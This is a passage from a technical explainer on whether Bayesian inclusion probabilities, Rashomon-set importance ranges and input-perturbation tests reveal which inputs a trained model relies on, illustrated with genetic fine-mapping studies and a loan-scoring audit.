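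The failure rate does not directly measure calibration. In the idealised simulations, COJO-ABF had a failure rate of only 2.6% but was severely miscalibrated. ABF had a rate of 12%, but 70% of the variants that failed were causal, because when given data from more people it often switched from one causal variant to another. A method can also make the same mistake at both sample sizes. In the earlier example with income in dollars, the false claim about neighbourhood wealth became more certain with more records, so it would have counted as a successful replication.

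Replication in a separate sample is a stricter test, but it depends heavily on the sample's size. Wu, Zheng and colleagues analyse the whole genome together instead of one region at a time in *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, and report better error control and replication than existing methods. In simulations in the paper's preprint, about 33% of the variants with inclusion probabilities above 0.9 in one sample of 100,000 people were also above 0.9 in another sample of the same size. The figure rose to 71% when the second sample had 200,000 people. Both comparisons used the same variants, so most of the failures in the smaller one came from a lack of evidence rather than from false claims.

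### How many small effects produce false claims

To find the cause of the high failure rates, Cui and colleagues simulated traits using the real DNA of 149,630 people. They included five complications that standard fine-mapping ignores:

- errors in the DNA data
- causal variants missing from the data
- an unusual distribution of effect sizes
- differences in ancestry that also affect the trait
- many small effects besides the few large ones

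The small effects were typically about a hundredth of the size of the large ones. When the small effects accounted for 75% of the genetic influence on the trait, variants with a probability of at least 90% had an average probability of about 97%, but only about 80% of them were causal. Variants with small effects counted as causal, so the other 20% had no effect. Data errors, missing variants and unusual effect sizes did not cause miscalibration. Differences in ancestry caused it only when the researchers used ordinary regression instead of their usual method, which partly corrects for such differences.

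Small effects can add up to a false claim that an input matters. Suppose 20 uncorrelated inputs each affect loan repayment slightly, with a coefficient of 0.03 when all variables are measured in standard deviations. Another input has no effect but has a correlation of 0.2 with each of the 20. Its correlation with repayment is 20 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.12, four times that of any of the 20.

With 10,000 typical records, g = 10,000 and equal prior probability for every subset, the irrelevant input has an inclusion probability of practically 1, while each of the 20 real predictors has a probability of about 0.01. The correct subset is among the candidates and fits better, with an R-squared of 0.018 against 0.0144 for the irrelevant input alone. But it is penalized for 19 more inputs, and the better fit outweighs this penalty only at about 57,000 records.

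### Allowing for small effects

Cui and colleagues added a term for small effects to both methods and called the new versions SuSiE-inf and FINEMAP-inf. The model is

y = X(β + α) + ε

where β contains a few larger effects and is 0 for all other variants. Every variant also has a small effect in α, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The method estimates τ² separately for each region. An inclusion probability now refers only to β. It is the probability that a variant has a larger effect than the background, rather than any effect at all. This resembles George and McCulloch's proposal to replace the spike at 0 with a narrow distribution.

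The new versions were better calibrated than the originals in the simulations with many small effects, and found almost as many of the large effects. In the UK Biobank, SuSiE-inf had a much lower replication failure rate than SuSiE, though still higher than in idealised simulations. Variants with inclusion probabilities above 0.9 only under SuSiE-inf were 58% more enriched in functional DNA than those above 0.9 only under SuSiE. The corresponding difference for FINEMAP was 38%, which could have been due to chance.

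Calibration improved, but 16% fewer variants had inclusion probabilities above 0.9 (1,578, down from 1,876), and SuSiE-inf produced 42% fewer credible sets than SuSiE. The extra term also doesn't improve calibration under every kind of wrong model. SuSiE-inf was more miscalibrated than SuSiE in the simulations where ordinary regression left differences in ancestry uncorrected.

McCreight, Cho and colleagues (2025) introduced a later version, SuSiE-ash, in *SuSiE 2.0* to recover some of the lost findings. It allows the background effects to vary more in size. They report that it reduced the false discovery rate by a factor of 1.5 to 3 without losing power. According to Stephens Lab's *News and Updates*, its calibration lies between that of SuSiE and SuSiE-inf.

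The developers' tutorial, Stephens Lab's *Fine-mapping with SuSiE-ash and SuSiE-inf*, compares all three on one simulated data set with 1,000 people, 5,000 variants and 23 real effects.

| Method | Credible sets reported | Sets containing a causal variant |
|---|---|---|
| SuSiE | 5 | 1 |
| SuSiE-inf | 1 | 1 |
| SuSiE-ash | 3 | 3 |

SuSiE's sets are supposed to contain a causal variant 95% of the time, but four of the five did not. The top variant in one of the false sets had no effect, but its correlations with several causal variants gave it a strong association with the trait, as in the lending example. Raising the purity threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 left three sets. At least two of these were still false, because irrelevant variants can be highly correlated with each other.

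SuSiE-inf's single set included the variant with the largest effect, which SuSiE-ash missed. That variant had almost no association with the trait by itself because other variants masked its effect. The developers chose this data set to illustrate the problem, so the table shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

### When some records lack an input

Geneticists often combine results from several studies, but some studies lack data on some variants. Standard fine-mapping ignores these gaps. Kartau and Pirinen (2025), in *FINEMAP-miss*, tested the consequences of ignoring them in a region with 1,925 variants. They simulated traits with one to three causal variants, combined results from separate cohorts, and removed some of the data for 20% of the variants. Causal variants always had data from only one cohort.

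Standard FINEMAP was severely miscalibrated. In most groups of variants with similar probabilities, the share that was causal was far below the reported probability. A common fix estimates each missing result from correlated variants. With two cohorts and 200,000 people in total, this worked about as well as the researchers' own method, FINEMAP-miss, which models the gaps directly, but it worked less well with ten cohorts and a million people. The table shows the averages for simulations with one causal variant that the original DNA data had measured poorly.

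| | FINEMAP with estimated results | FINEMAP-miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of causal variants, 200,000 people | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Expected number of causal variants, 1,000,000 people | 1.58 | 1.07 |
| Highest probability of a non-causal variant, 200,000 people | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Highest probability of a non-causal variant, 1,000,000 people | 0.41 | 0.04 |

Every case had exactly one true causal variant. Small errors in the estimated results had little effect with 200,000 people, but in the larger analysis FINEMAP treated them as evidence for additional causal variants.

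Missing data can also lead to different probabilities for inputs that should be interchangeable. In breast cancer data, two variants are perfectly correlated in reference populations, but only one was present in both of the combined studies. After an approximate correction for the missing data, FINEMAP gave them very different probabilities. A lender could have a similar problem if it had payslip income for every applicant but tax-return income for only some.

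### Edges in simulated networks

Researchers also use Bayesian averaging to work out which variables in a network directly influence which others. Each variable has its own regression, and an edge from one variable to another means the first is an input to the second's regression. The probability of an edge is therefore an inclusion probability.

In *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation*, Nazari, Arashi and Sadeghkhani (2026) checked the calibration of inclusion probabilities on 12 random networks of 25 variables each, with 7,200 possible edges in total.

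| Stated probability | Edges | Mean stated probability | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 7,046 | 0.00 | 1.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30 | 0.28 | 6.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 11 | 0.46 | 9% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.68 | 100% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 109 | 0.99 | 93.6% |

They conclude that calibration is good at the extremes and that readers should be cautious about the middle. The middle rows contain few edges, but the probabilities implied that about eight out of 30 would be real and only two were, which is unlikely to be chance.

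The counts in the top and bottom rows are less reassuring than the percentages. Seven of the 109 edges in the top row were false, while the stated probabilities implied about one. In the bottom row, about 127 of the 7,046 edges (1.8%) were real, while a mean probability that rounds to 0.00 implies at most 35. The networks had about 236 real edges in total, so the method gave more than half of them a probability below 0.2.

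The simulated data came from linear regressions with normally distributed noise, as the candidate models assume, so a wrong model form can't explain these errors. The random walk over networks is a more likely cause. It starts from a network with no edges and changes one edge at a time. In a separate test with 20 variables, Nazari and colleagues found that 6,000 steps gave only about as much information about the edges they tracked as one independent draw would. In another test, the method found only about half of the 18 real edges.

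The scoring formula can also create false confidence about an edge's direction. Some networks with differently directed edges fit any data from these models equally well. In all 174 groups of such networks examined, the formula favoured one network over the others. For a chain of three variables, it favoured one by a factor of about 5 trillion.

SuSiE's computation has a similar weakness. Callahan and Zhu (2026) found in *SuSiNE* that a single run can settle on one explanation without exploring others that fit the data equally well, so they combine many runs with different settings.

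### What carries over to trained models

These studies all concern question A, which inputs affect or predict an outcome. None of them involves a trained model, so their error rates can't be used to correct an inclusion probability meant to answer question B.

For question A, these results give lenders reason for caution. Claims with a stated probability near 0.99 failed several times as often as they should have, even under favorable conditions. Fine-mapping has hundreds of thousands of records and methods that researchers have refined for years, and the simulated networks matched the form of the candidate models exactly. A lender whose repayment data has fewer records and more complicated relationships has little reason to expect better results.

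Small effects are probably a common problem in trained models too, because a neural network usually responds at least slightly to most of its inputs. But in the lending example, an auditor who fits candidates to the model's outputs can draw all 21 inputs independently, which avoids the false claims that small effects cause.

Even past applicants could be enough if the trained model f is linear. Suppose f is the sum of the 20 real inputs. The irrelevant input alone then explains 80% of the variance in the scores, but the 20 inputs together explain all of it. With g = 100, the posterior overwhelmingly favours the correct subset after 100 applicants, compared with about 57,000 when using repayment records. Fewer applicants are needed because the scores, unlike repayment, contain no noise. A curved f would weaken this advantage.

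### A test on models with known reliance

None of the studies cited here compares inclusion probabilities with the inputs that a trained model is known by construction to use. The coverage test of BayesLIME compared its intervals with the coefficients of a larger surrogate, so it doesn't do this either. Researchers could run such a test as follows:

1. Take a data set with 20 correlated inputs and choose at random which of them a model will receive.
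2. Train the model on those inputs only, so that it cannot depend on the others.
3. Change each input the model receives, and record how much the output moves.
4. Compute inclusion probabilities from the training labels, from the model's outputs on past records, and from its outputs on independently drawn inputs.
5. Repeat this for many models, group the claims by stated probability, and count how many are true.

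The third step is necessary because a model may ignore an input it receives, or respond to it too weakly to matter. The researchers would have to decide how large a response counts as use, and should report results for several thresholds.

Choosing the inputs at random biases the test against probabilities computed from the labels. If each model receives half of the inputs and uses all of them, a claim based on the labels is true about half of the time, whether its stated probability is 0.98 or 0.11. Developers usually choose inputs that predict the outcome, so the test should also include models trained in the ordinary way on all 20 inputs, with reliance established by changing each input.

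The models should include linear functions, curved ones, products of inputs and sums of many small effects. For linear functions, the probabilities would probably be too cautious. With 100 independent queries and g = 100, an unused input gets a probability of 0.09, but the model would use none of the inputs given that probability.

Calibration also depends on the share of inputs that the models use. Suppose a method gives each input a prior probability of 0.5, and its reported probabilities of 0.80 are calibrated on models that use half of their inputs. A probability of 0.80 then corresponds to evidence of 4 to 1. For models that use only a tenth of their inputs, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the same evidence supports a probability of only 0.31. A method could therefore look calibrated when tested on models that all use the same share of their inputs, but fail on other models.

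The test would also have to be large. In the network study, only 45 of the 7,200 edges had a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. At that rate, collecting 400 claims with probabilities in that range would take 3,200 models with 20 inputs each. Highly correlated inputs would produce such probabilities more often, at least when the probabilities come from labels or past records. Claims about the same model are not independent, so the researchers should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole models rather than single claims.

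## Inclusion measured across many flexible models

Most candidate models in the earlier sections were linear regressions, which caused several of the errors. Many AI models are not linear, so an obvious remedy is to use flexible candidates too. Some researchers build inclusion indicators into a neural network and weight the resulting networks by posterior probability. Others collect the near-optimal models and report how much their reliance on an input varies.

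### Neural networks with inclusion indicators

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function to the total. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, also give every weight an indicator γ, which is 1 if the connection exists and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a unit is then

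a = o(w₀ + Σ γₖ · wₖ · aₖ)

where the aₖ are the values the unit receives, the wₖ are their weights, w₀ is a constant and o is the nonlinear function. The prior on each weight combines a spike at 0 with a normal slab, as in the regressions. Every pattern of zeros and ones is a candidate model, so a network with 1,544 weights has 2^1544 of them.

In an ordinary network, an input has to pass through every layer, so even a straight-line effect goes through several nonlinear functions. In an "input-skip" network, every layer also receives the original inputs. An input such as income could then have no connection at all, connect directly to the output as a linear term, or enter at an earlier layer, which allows curves and interactions.

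Training and pruning work as follows:

1. Give every connection a probability α of being on and a normal distribution for its weight.
2. Adjust these numbers by gradient descent, to bring the approximate distribution as close as possible to the posterior.
3. Keep the connections with α above 0.5, which applies the median probability rule to weights instead of inputs.
4. Delete every connection that isn't on an unbroken path from an input to the output. Høyheim and colleagues call the remaining routes "active paths".

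An input without an active path can't affect the output of the pruned network, whatever the probabilities were.

### What the networks included

Høyheim and colleagues first used artificial data with four inputs, in which the label depended almost entirely on whether x1 + x2 was above its median. The third input had no effect on the label but was partly a copy of x1, with a correlation between 0 and 0.99. They trained on 64,000 examples, repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, and counted the runs that included each input. They tried two approximations to the posterior, one that treats all the weights as independent and one that allows some dependence within a layer.

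Both versions included x1 and x2 in every run and never included x4, which was unrelated to everything. With a correlation of 0 or 0.11, they also left out x3 and typically pruned the 1,544 weights to two. At 0.71 the version with dependence included x3 in all ten runs, and at 0.99 both versions did. On a second data set, which added squares and a product of x1 and x2, the networks classified about 99.8% of new cases correctly, compared with about 56% for Bayesian linear models. Both versions left out x3 except at a correlation of 0.99, where they again included it in every run.

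Including x3 is a mistake when answering question A (which inputs predict the outcome), and the agreement of ten runs makes that answer look more certain than it is. But the pruned networks do connect x3 to the output. If a lender deployed one of them, "the model uses x3" would correctly answer question B (which inputs this trained model uses).

On images of handwritten digits, the version of the method with dependence kept a median of 887 out of 1.3 million connection weights and still classified 96.7% of new images correctly. Its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about half a percentage point on average. On breast cancer data the gap was about 15 points, compared with 5 for a rival Bayesian network. These gaps measure the calibration of predictions, such as whether tumours with a 90% predicted chance of being malignant are malignant 90% of the time, but not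 the calibration of the inclusion probabilities for inputs.

The networks don't directly give an inclusion probability for each input, because the indicators belong to weights. In the breast cancer network, each of the 30 inputs has 101 outgoing connections. If each of an input's connections independently had a 0.01 probability of being on, the median probability rule would drop them all. Yet there would be a 64% chance that at least one was on, although not every such connection leads to the output. Similarly, a prior probability of only 0.1 on each weight implies a probability above 0.9999 that at least one of the 101 connections is on.

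### Intervals for importance instead of indicators

Different sets of weights can also produce the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Liu (2019), in *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore measures importance from the function itself, as the average squared slope over the n records:

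ψⱼ(f) = (1/n) Σ (∂f/∂xⱼ)²

This is close to reliance as defined earlier, since it measures how fast the output changes when input j changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A Bayesian network gives a posterior distribution for this slope, because each network in the posterior has its own.

Liu proves that this posterior concentrates on an input's true importance at least as fast as the network's predictions approach the true function. Liu also proves that, after a correction, 95% intervals for the importance contain the true value 95% of the time in large samples. The correction is needed because the importance estimate is an average of squares, which noise makes positive even for an irrelevant input.

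The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the true function closely enough for practical purposes, and that the noise is normal with a known variance. The number of inputs must stay fixed as records accumulate, and the width of the network must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of records. The guarantee applies to the exact posterior, and computing that requires random-walk methods that Liu acknowledges can be infeasible for large data sets.

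In simulations, Liu found that the spread and shape of the posterior approached what the theory predicts. Liu also used the intervals to pick out five relevant inputs from 200. With 500 records, this method scored 0.92, where 1 means selecting exactly the right inputs. A network with spike-and-slab priors on its input weights scored 0.57, which supports the objection to reading importance from weights. The data came from a small neural network, so they met the theory's main assumption. In a separate test with a function the network couldn't represent, the importance estimates still converged, but much more slowly.

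The "true importance" in these theorems belongs to the process that generated the outcomes, so the intervals answer question A.

Bayesian additive regression trees, which Chipman, George and McCulloch developed, are another flexible option. They average over many sums of small decision trees. Software commonly reports the share of splits that use each input. These shares add up to 1, so they are not inclusion probabilities. With 50 equally useful inputs, each would get a share of about 0.02. Irrelevant inputs usually get some splits too.

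### When the lender deploys the average

The inclusion probabilities from training labels did not describe f because f was a separate model. This problem mostly goes away if the lender deploys the Bayesian average itself, because the probabilities then describe parts of the deployed system. Their meaning still depends on how the lender turns the average into scores. The table uses the original loan example with 100 records, where neighbourhood wealth has an inclusion probability of 0.11.

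| What the lender deploys | Does the score use neighbourhood wealth? |
|---|---|
| The weighted average of the four regressions | Yes, with a coefficient of 0.02 |
| One regression drawn at random for each applicant, according to its weight | For about 11% of applicants |
| The regression that the median probability rule selects | No |
| A neural network trained separately on the same records | The probability of 0.11 doesn't answer this |

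The weighted average certainly uses neighbourhood wealth, because two of its regressions do. The inclusion probability of 0.11 is the share of the weight that those two regressions hold. It is neither the probability that the system uses neighbourhood wealth nor the size of the effect. With all variables in standard deviations, the coefficient is 0.02 for neighbourhood wealth and 0.68 for income. The inclusion probability is a literal frequency of use only when a system selects one regression at random, according to the weights, for each prediction.

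The same distinctions apply to neural networks. A lender who deploys the pruned network of Høyheim and colleagues can list its active paths. If the lender instead averages predictions over the full posterior, the resulting system probably responds at least slightly to every input. If the lender trains an ordinary network on the same records, the Bayesian network provides only indirect evidence about that network. Making the candidate models flexible corrects their functional form, but it doesn't make their inclusion probabilities a measure of what f relies on.

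An auditor could instead train the Bayesian network on the outputs of f. This surrogate could represent products of inputs, but the auditor would have to train and check a second neural network, and its inclusion probabilities would still depend on an approximate posterior.

### How approximation and size limit these networks

That approximation is much harder to check than the average over four regressions, because Høyheim and colleagues can't enumerate the candidate networks. Their simpler version also treats every weight as independent. In the regressions, the same kind of assumption could make a posterior split evenly between two correlated inputs look like near certainty about one of them. This error can arise in more ways in a network, since many combinations of weights can produce the same predictions.

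The result also depends on where training starts. If most connections start with inclusion probabilities near 1, training removes unneeded ones and usually ends with a denser, more accurate network. If they start near 0, training adds connections and usually ends with a sparser network. An exact posterior would not depend on the starting point, so some of the difference comes from the algorithm rather than the evidence.

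AI systems in current use pose a further obstacle, because active paths are defined only for networks in which fully connected layers link the inputs to the output. Høyheim and colleagues attached their method to convolutional networks, which are designed for images, and to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The combination raised accuracy on some tasks, for example from about 58% to 77% on photographs of three facial expressions with a convolutional network. But the researchers could no longer trace paths from individual pixels to the output, so they lost the explanations.

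### Model class reliance

The near-optimal set avoids posterior probabilities altogether. For a class of models F, a reference model f_ref and a margin ε, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici write it as follows:

R(ε) = all models f in F with error(f) ≤ error(f_ref) + ε

If MR(f) is their ratio of a model's error after scrambling an input to its error before, the lowest and highest reliance in the set are

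MCR₋ = min MR(f) and MCR₊ = max MR(f), over all f in R(ε)

"Model class reliance" is the range of how much the good models in a class rely on an input. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the input. If the upper end is close to 1, no good model's accuracy depends much on the input.

For the loan records, F contains every linear model of income and neighbourhood wealth, and the reference is the model that fits best. The margin is a percentage of the reference model's error.

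| Margin | Reliance on income | Reliance on neighbourhood wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (best model only) | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 1.7 to 3.9 | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.0 to 7.5 | 1.0 to 3.1 |

If a model counts as good when its error is within 1% of the best model's, every good model relies on income. If the margin is 10%, a good model doesn't have to rely on income, because a model that uses neighbourhood wealth alone has an error 8% above the best. The conclusion about income therefore depends on whether an 8% larger error is acceptable, which the analyst can't determine from the records.

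The high upper limits have a different cause. With a 10% margin, the set contains a model with a coefficient of 1.3 for income and −0.6 for neighbourhood wealth. The two effects largely cancel for most applicants, so the errors stay small, but scrambling income stops them cancelling, and the errors grow. Few training methods would produce this model from these records. The range covers every model that fits well enough but doesn't show which ones a lender is likely to get.

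A range also differs from a 95% interval. More records make its two ends more precise, but the gap between them remains because the good models really differ in their reliance.

### Sampling error and inputs nobody recorded

The error of each model on a finite set of records is only an estimate, so a model that belongs in the near-optimal set may miss the cut by chance. Donnelly and colleagues prove how much wider the margin must be to prevent this. For a model's rate of wrong classifications, the extra margin is

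√( ln(C/δ) / (2n) )

where C is an upper limit on the number of models in the set and δ is the accepted chance of missing any of them. With a million models, 10,000 records and δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of error. With 100 records it is 0.28, which would let in nearly any model.

Donnelly and colleagues' method for unrecorded inputs builds on this. Suppose a lender never recorded whether borrowers were self-employed, and income predicts repayment through one function for the self-employed and another for everyone else. If both functions have errors below some limit on the full set of records, both belong to the near-optimal set with that limit, so the range of importance values across the set covers both. The method also widens the range to allow for sampling error in the importance values and for differences between the groups.

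The researchers tested the method on data from four sources, including COMPAS and the credit-scoring company FICO, with artificial labels that depended on a hidden group. The ranges contained the true importance in more than the guaranteed 80% of trials. However, the researchers gave the method the correct error limit and allowance for group differences, both of which a real user would have to guess.

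The credit example from Donnelly and colleagues shows how much the guess matters. The best small decision tree for the FICO data misclassified 29% of borrowers, and every near-optimal tree relied on a risk score bought from an outside agency. When they allowed an error of 32%, the lower end of the range for reliance on that score reached zero, so a good model might not need it at all. The extra three percentage points are about the same size as the correction for sampling error in the example above.

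### Counting how often good models use an input

A range shows only the extremes, so several methods also report how common reliance on an input is within the set. In 2023, Jon Donnelly and three co-authors proposed the Rashomon importance distribution. It finds the set of near-optimal models for each of many bootstrap resamples of the data, records an input's importance in every model, and averages the resulting distributions over the resamples. An importance that appears only because of a few unusual records gets little weight, as with the bagged posterior. The later work on unrecorded inputs points out that this method isn't valid if an important input is missing from the data.

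Kowal starts with one Bayesian model, which can be flexible, and fits linear regressions to its predictions instead of the original outcomes. For each subset size, a search keeps the 15 or 100 best-fitting subsets of inputs. A subset is "acceptable" if the Bayesian model gives it at least a 10% chance of predicting new data better than the subset with the best cross-validated accuracy. An input's importance is the share of acceptable subsets that contain it, and Kowal calls an input that appears in all of them a "keystone". Two inputs that are each common but rarely appear together are probably substitutes.

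The smallest acceptable subset identified the relevant inputs well when the data were informative. In simulations with 500 records, 50 inputs and a strong signal, it contained all the relevant inputs and left out 99% of the irrelevant ones. With 50 records and a weak signal, it contained only 22% of the relevant inputs. The share of acceptable subsets that include a given input is harder to trust, because it depends on how the subsets are searched for. Kowal's search found up to ten times as many acceptable subsets as the alternatives, with the same accuracy.

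*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026; a different Liu) avoids this dependence by finding every near-optimal subset up to a given size. Its algorithm divides the possible subsets into branches, such as those with income and those without. For each branch, it calculates a lower limit on the error of any model inside. It discards the branch if that limit is above the margin and divides it again otherwise. Processing thousands of branches at once on a graphics chip makes this practical for some large problems. When there are too many near-optimal subsets to store, the algorithm keeps a chosen number of the best ones.

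In one test, Liu and Lodi simulated 1,000 records with 1,000 inputs, of which every hundredth one affected the labels. From more than 10^23 possible models with at most ten inputs, they kept the 1,000 best. The inputs that appeared most often in these models were all relevant except input 599, which has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with input 600, a relevant input. The two had similar importance scores, which correctly suggested that either could substitute for the other but didn't show which one had produced the labels.

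Trees are harder to count. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that a near-optimal set can contain more than 10^12 trees even with ten inputs and a depth of four. At a million trees per second, examining them all would take more than 11 days. Users also rarely know a suitable margin in advance. The paper's algorithm therefore lists trees from best to worst, so users can choose when to stop instead of choosing a margin, and still have the best trees.

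All of these shares depend on what counts as a separate model. In the loan example with a margin of 1%, income alone and both inputs together qualify out of the four subsets, so income's share is 1 and neighbourhood wealth's is 0.5. Neighbourhood wealth adds almost nothing to the predictions, but it gets 0.5 because adding it doesn't make them worse. With a margin of 10%, neighbourhood wealth alone also qualifies, and each input has a share of 0.67. Two trees that make the same splits in a different order can also give identical predictions but count as two models.

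### Posterior weights compared with a fixed margin

A small example shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose a lender has two income figures for each applicant, one from payslips and one from tax returns, with a correlation of 0.998. Repayment depends on the payslip figure, which has an R-squared of 0.500. The tax-return figure has 0.498, so its error is 0.4% larger, and using both figures does no better than using the payslip figure alone. The posterior rows use typical records, g = n and equal prior probability for every subset. The other rows give the share of near-optimal subsets that contain each figure.

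| Method | Payslip income | Tax-return income |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior, 100 records | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Posterior, 1,000 records | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Posterior, 10,000 records | practically 1 | 0.01 |
| Near-optimal subsets, 0.1% margin | 1 | 0.50 |
| Near-optimal subsets, 1% margin | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The posterior turns a difference of 0.4% into near certainty as records accumulate. For two regressions of the same size, the odds in favour of the better one are about

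(1 + m)^(n/2)

where m is the relative difference in error. With m = 0.01, they are 1.6 to 1 at 100 records, about 145 to 1 at 1,000 and more than 10^21 to 1 at 10,000. Keeping only the models within odds of 100 to 1 of the best is therefore like using a near-optimal set with a margin of about 9.2/n. The margin is roughly 9% with 100 records and 0.09% with 10,000.

For question A, a shrinking margin makes sense if one of the candidates is correct. Payslip income is the true predictor in this example, and enough records should make that clear. When every candidate is wrong, the same arithmetic produces the overconfident weights described earlier. A fixed margin doesn't magnify small differences, but it also doesn't use the evidence in 10,000 records to distinguish the two figures. In the table, raising the margin from 0.1% to 1% lowers the share for payslip income from 1 to 0.67, and no number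 of records can show which margin is right.

Kowal's rule falls between the two. Its default margin is zero, but it accepts any subset with a reasonable chance of predicting at least as well as the best one. By a rough calculation, the rule would stop accepting tax-return income alone at about 1,600 records.

For question C (which inputs other models trained on the same data would use), the right weights depend on how lenders choose models. A lender might not notice a 0.4% larger error, or might accept it because tax returns are easier to verify. A fixed margin represents this tolerance better than a posterior does, but neither method reproduces a particular training procedure. If the lender's procedure is available, running it many times with different seeds and resampled records gives a more direct answer.

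### What a range says about the deployed model

If f is in the near-optimal set, its reliance on each input lies within the reported range. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici made a similar assumption to reach their conclusion about COMPAS. Posterior weights don't give even this conditional guarantee, because the posterior can assign almost no probability to f.

The lender that scores applicants on neighbourhood wealth alone shows why it matters whether a model is in the set. With a margin of 1%, the range for reliance on income is 1.7 to 3.9, so an auditor would conclude that the lender's model uses income. In fact the model ignores income, so its ratio is 1, but it is outside the set because its error is 8% above the best. A margin of 10% includes the model and widens the range to 1.0 to 7.5. This range contains the model's ratio, but it doesn't show whether the model ignores income or depends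 on it heavily.

An accurate model can also fall outside the class. A neural network might predict as well as the best linear model and still respond sharply to neighbourhood wealth for a small group of applicants, which no linear model can do. An auditor can check the error of f with only its scores on past applicants and their repayment records, but to check that f belongs to the class, the auditor needs to know how the lender built it or to run it on new inputs, which would make the range unnecessary.

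## Testing reliance by changing the inputs

An auditor who can run the trained model f can test directly whether it uses neighbourhood wealth by changing that value for one applicant, keeping income the same and comparing the two scores. This test needs no candidate models, priors or surrogate, and it addresses question B (which inputs this trained model uses).

If f is deterministic, a single changed score proves that f depends on neighbourhood wealth, because a function that ignored it would have returned the same score. Some hosted systems give slightly different outputs for identical inputs, so the auditor should first enter the same applicant twice.

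An unchanged score proves much less. The model might use neighbourhood wealth only for other applicants, or respond only to larger changes.

### What 3,000 unchanged scores show

Suppose the auditor picks 3,000 applicants at random, gives each one the neighbourhood wealth of another random applicant, and finds that no score changes. Let p be the share of all such swaps that would change the score. The probability of no change in 3,000 independent swaps is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5% when p is 0.0998%. The 95% upper limit on p is therefore about 0.1%.

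Doctors use the same calculation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the shortcut 3/n to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in n operations. At n = 30, the shortcut gives 10%, already close to the exact limit of 9.5%.

The limit holds only for the kind of swap the auditor made. If f uses neighbourhood wealth only for a group that makes up one applicant in 10,000, then 3,000 random swaps have a 74% chance of missing the group. An auditor who suspects such a group should test its members directly. Swaps that put back the same value shouldn't count. For a yes-or-no input that splits applicants evenly, 3,000 random swaps include only about 1,500 real changes, so the limit is 0.2%. Comparing scores rather than decisions also helps, because a small change in score rarely changes the decision.

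A Bayesian analysis could turn the same result into a probability that no swap would ever change the score, but the prior would again affect the answer. Suppose two auditors both give p = 0 a prior probability of one half. The first spreads the remaining half evenly between 0 and 100% and gets a posterior probability of 99.97% that p = 0. The second spreads it evenly between 0 and 0.1% and gets 76%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to be uninformative can give conflicting advice. It still favors an informative prior over an upper limit, partly because using the limit in later calculations can lead to worse decisions. The 0.1% upper limit is not a best guess of p, but two auditors with the same swaps will at least compute the same limit.

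### Shuffling, ablation and conditional resampling

To measure how much f relies on an input, the auditor has to choose what replaces the original values. Permutation shuffles the input's values among the applicants, so it estimates the effect of giving someone a random applicant's value. Ablation deletes the input or sets it to a fixed reference value. The result depends on the reference value. If it is the average, f's output doesn't change for an applicant whose value is already average, however much f uses the input. Conditional resampling draws the new value from people whose other inputs are the same, so it estimates the effect of realistic variation.

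Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, work out two of these for linear models fitted by least squares. On average, shuffling an input raises the squared error per record by

2 · b² · (variance of the input)

where b is the input's coefficient. Conditional resampling replaces the variance with the part that remains once the other inputs are known. The same expressions give the mean squared change in the score of any linear model.

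The auditor should square the changes or take their absolute values before averaging them. In the earlier example where f returns the product of two inputs, each coded as +1 or −1, changing neighbourhood wealth from −1 to +1 raises the score for half the applicants and lowers it for the rest, so the average change is 0 even though every score changes.

All of these estimates have ordinary sampling intervals. If 40 of 1,000 random swaps change the lender's decision, the estimated frequency is 4%, with a 95% interval from 3.0% to 5.4%. For an average change, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of swaps. If the auditor reuses the same applicants in many swaps, the results aren't independent, so the auditor should resample whole applicants to find the margin of error. The interval reflects only chance in choosing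 applicants and replacement values, and more queries narrow it towards the true value for f.

### Applicants who don't exist

The main objection to changing inputs separately is that it creates unrealistic cases when the inputs are correlated. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy, where shuffling either input produces pregnant men. In the loan example, suppose income and neighbourhood wealth are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95. After shuffling, about 46% of applicants have a larger mismatch between the two than 99.9% of real applicants do.

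Shuffling one of two correlated inputs creates combinations of values that almost never appear in the training data, so the model's response to them depends on how it extrapolates. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on nine of ten inputs. Two of the nine were correlated with each other at 0.9 and had the same coefficients as three uncorrelated inputs. Shuffling ranked all five about equally in linear models. In random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, it ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a larger coefficient.

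In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended only on x1, and x2 was correlated with x1. The forest's predictions followed x1 where there were data, but also varied with x2 away from the data. Shuffling x2 created inputs in those empty regions, which made x2 look important.

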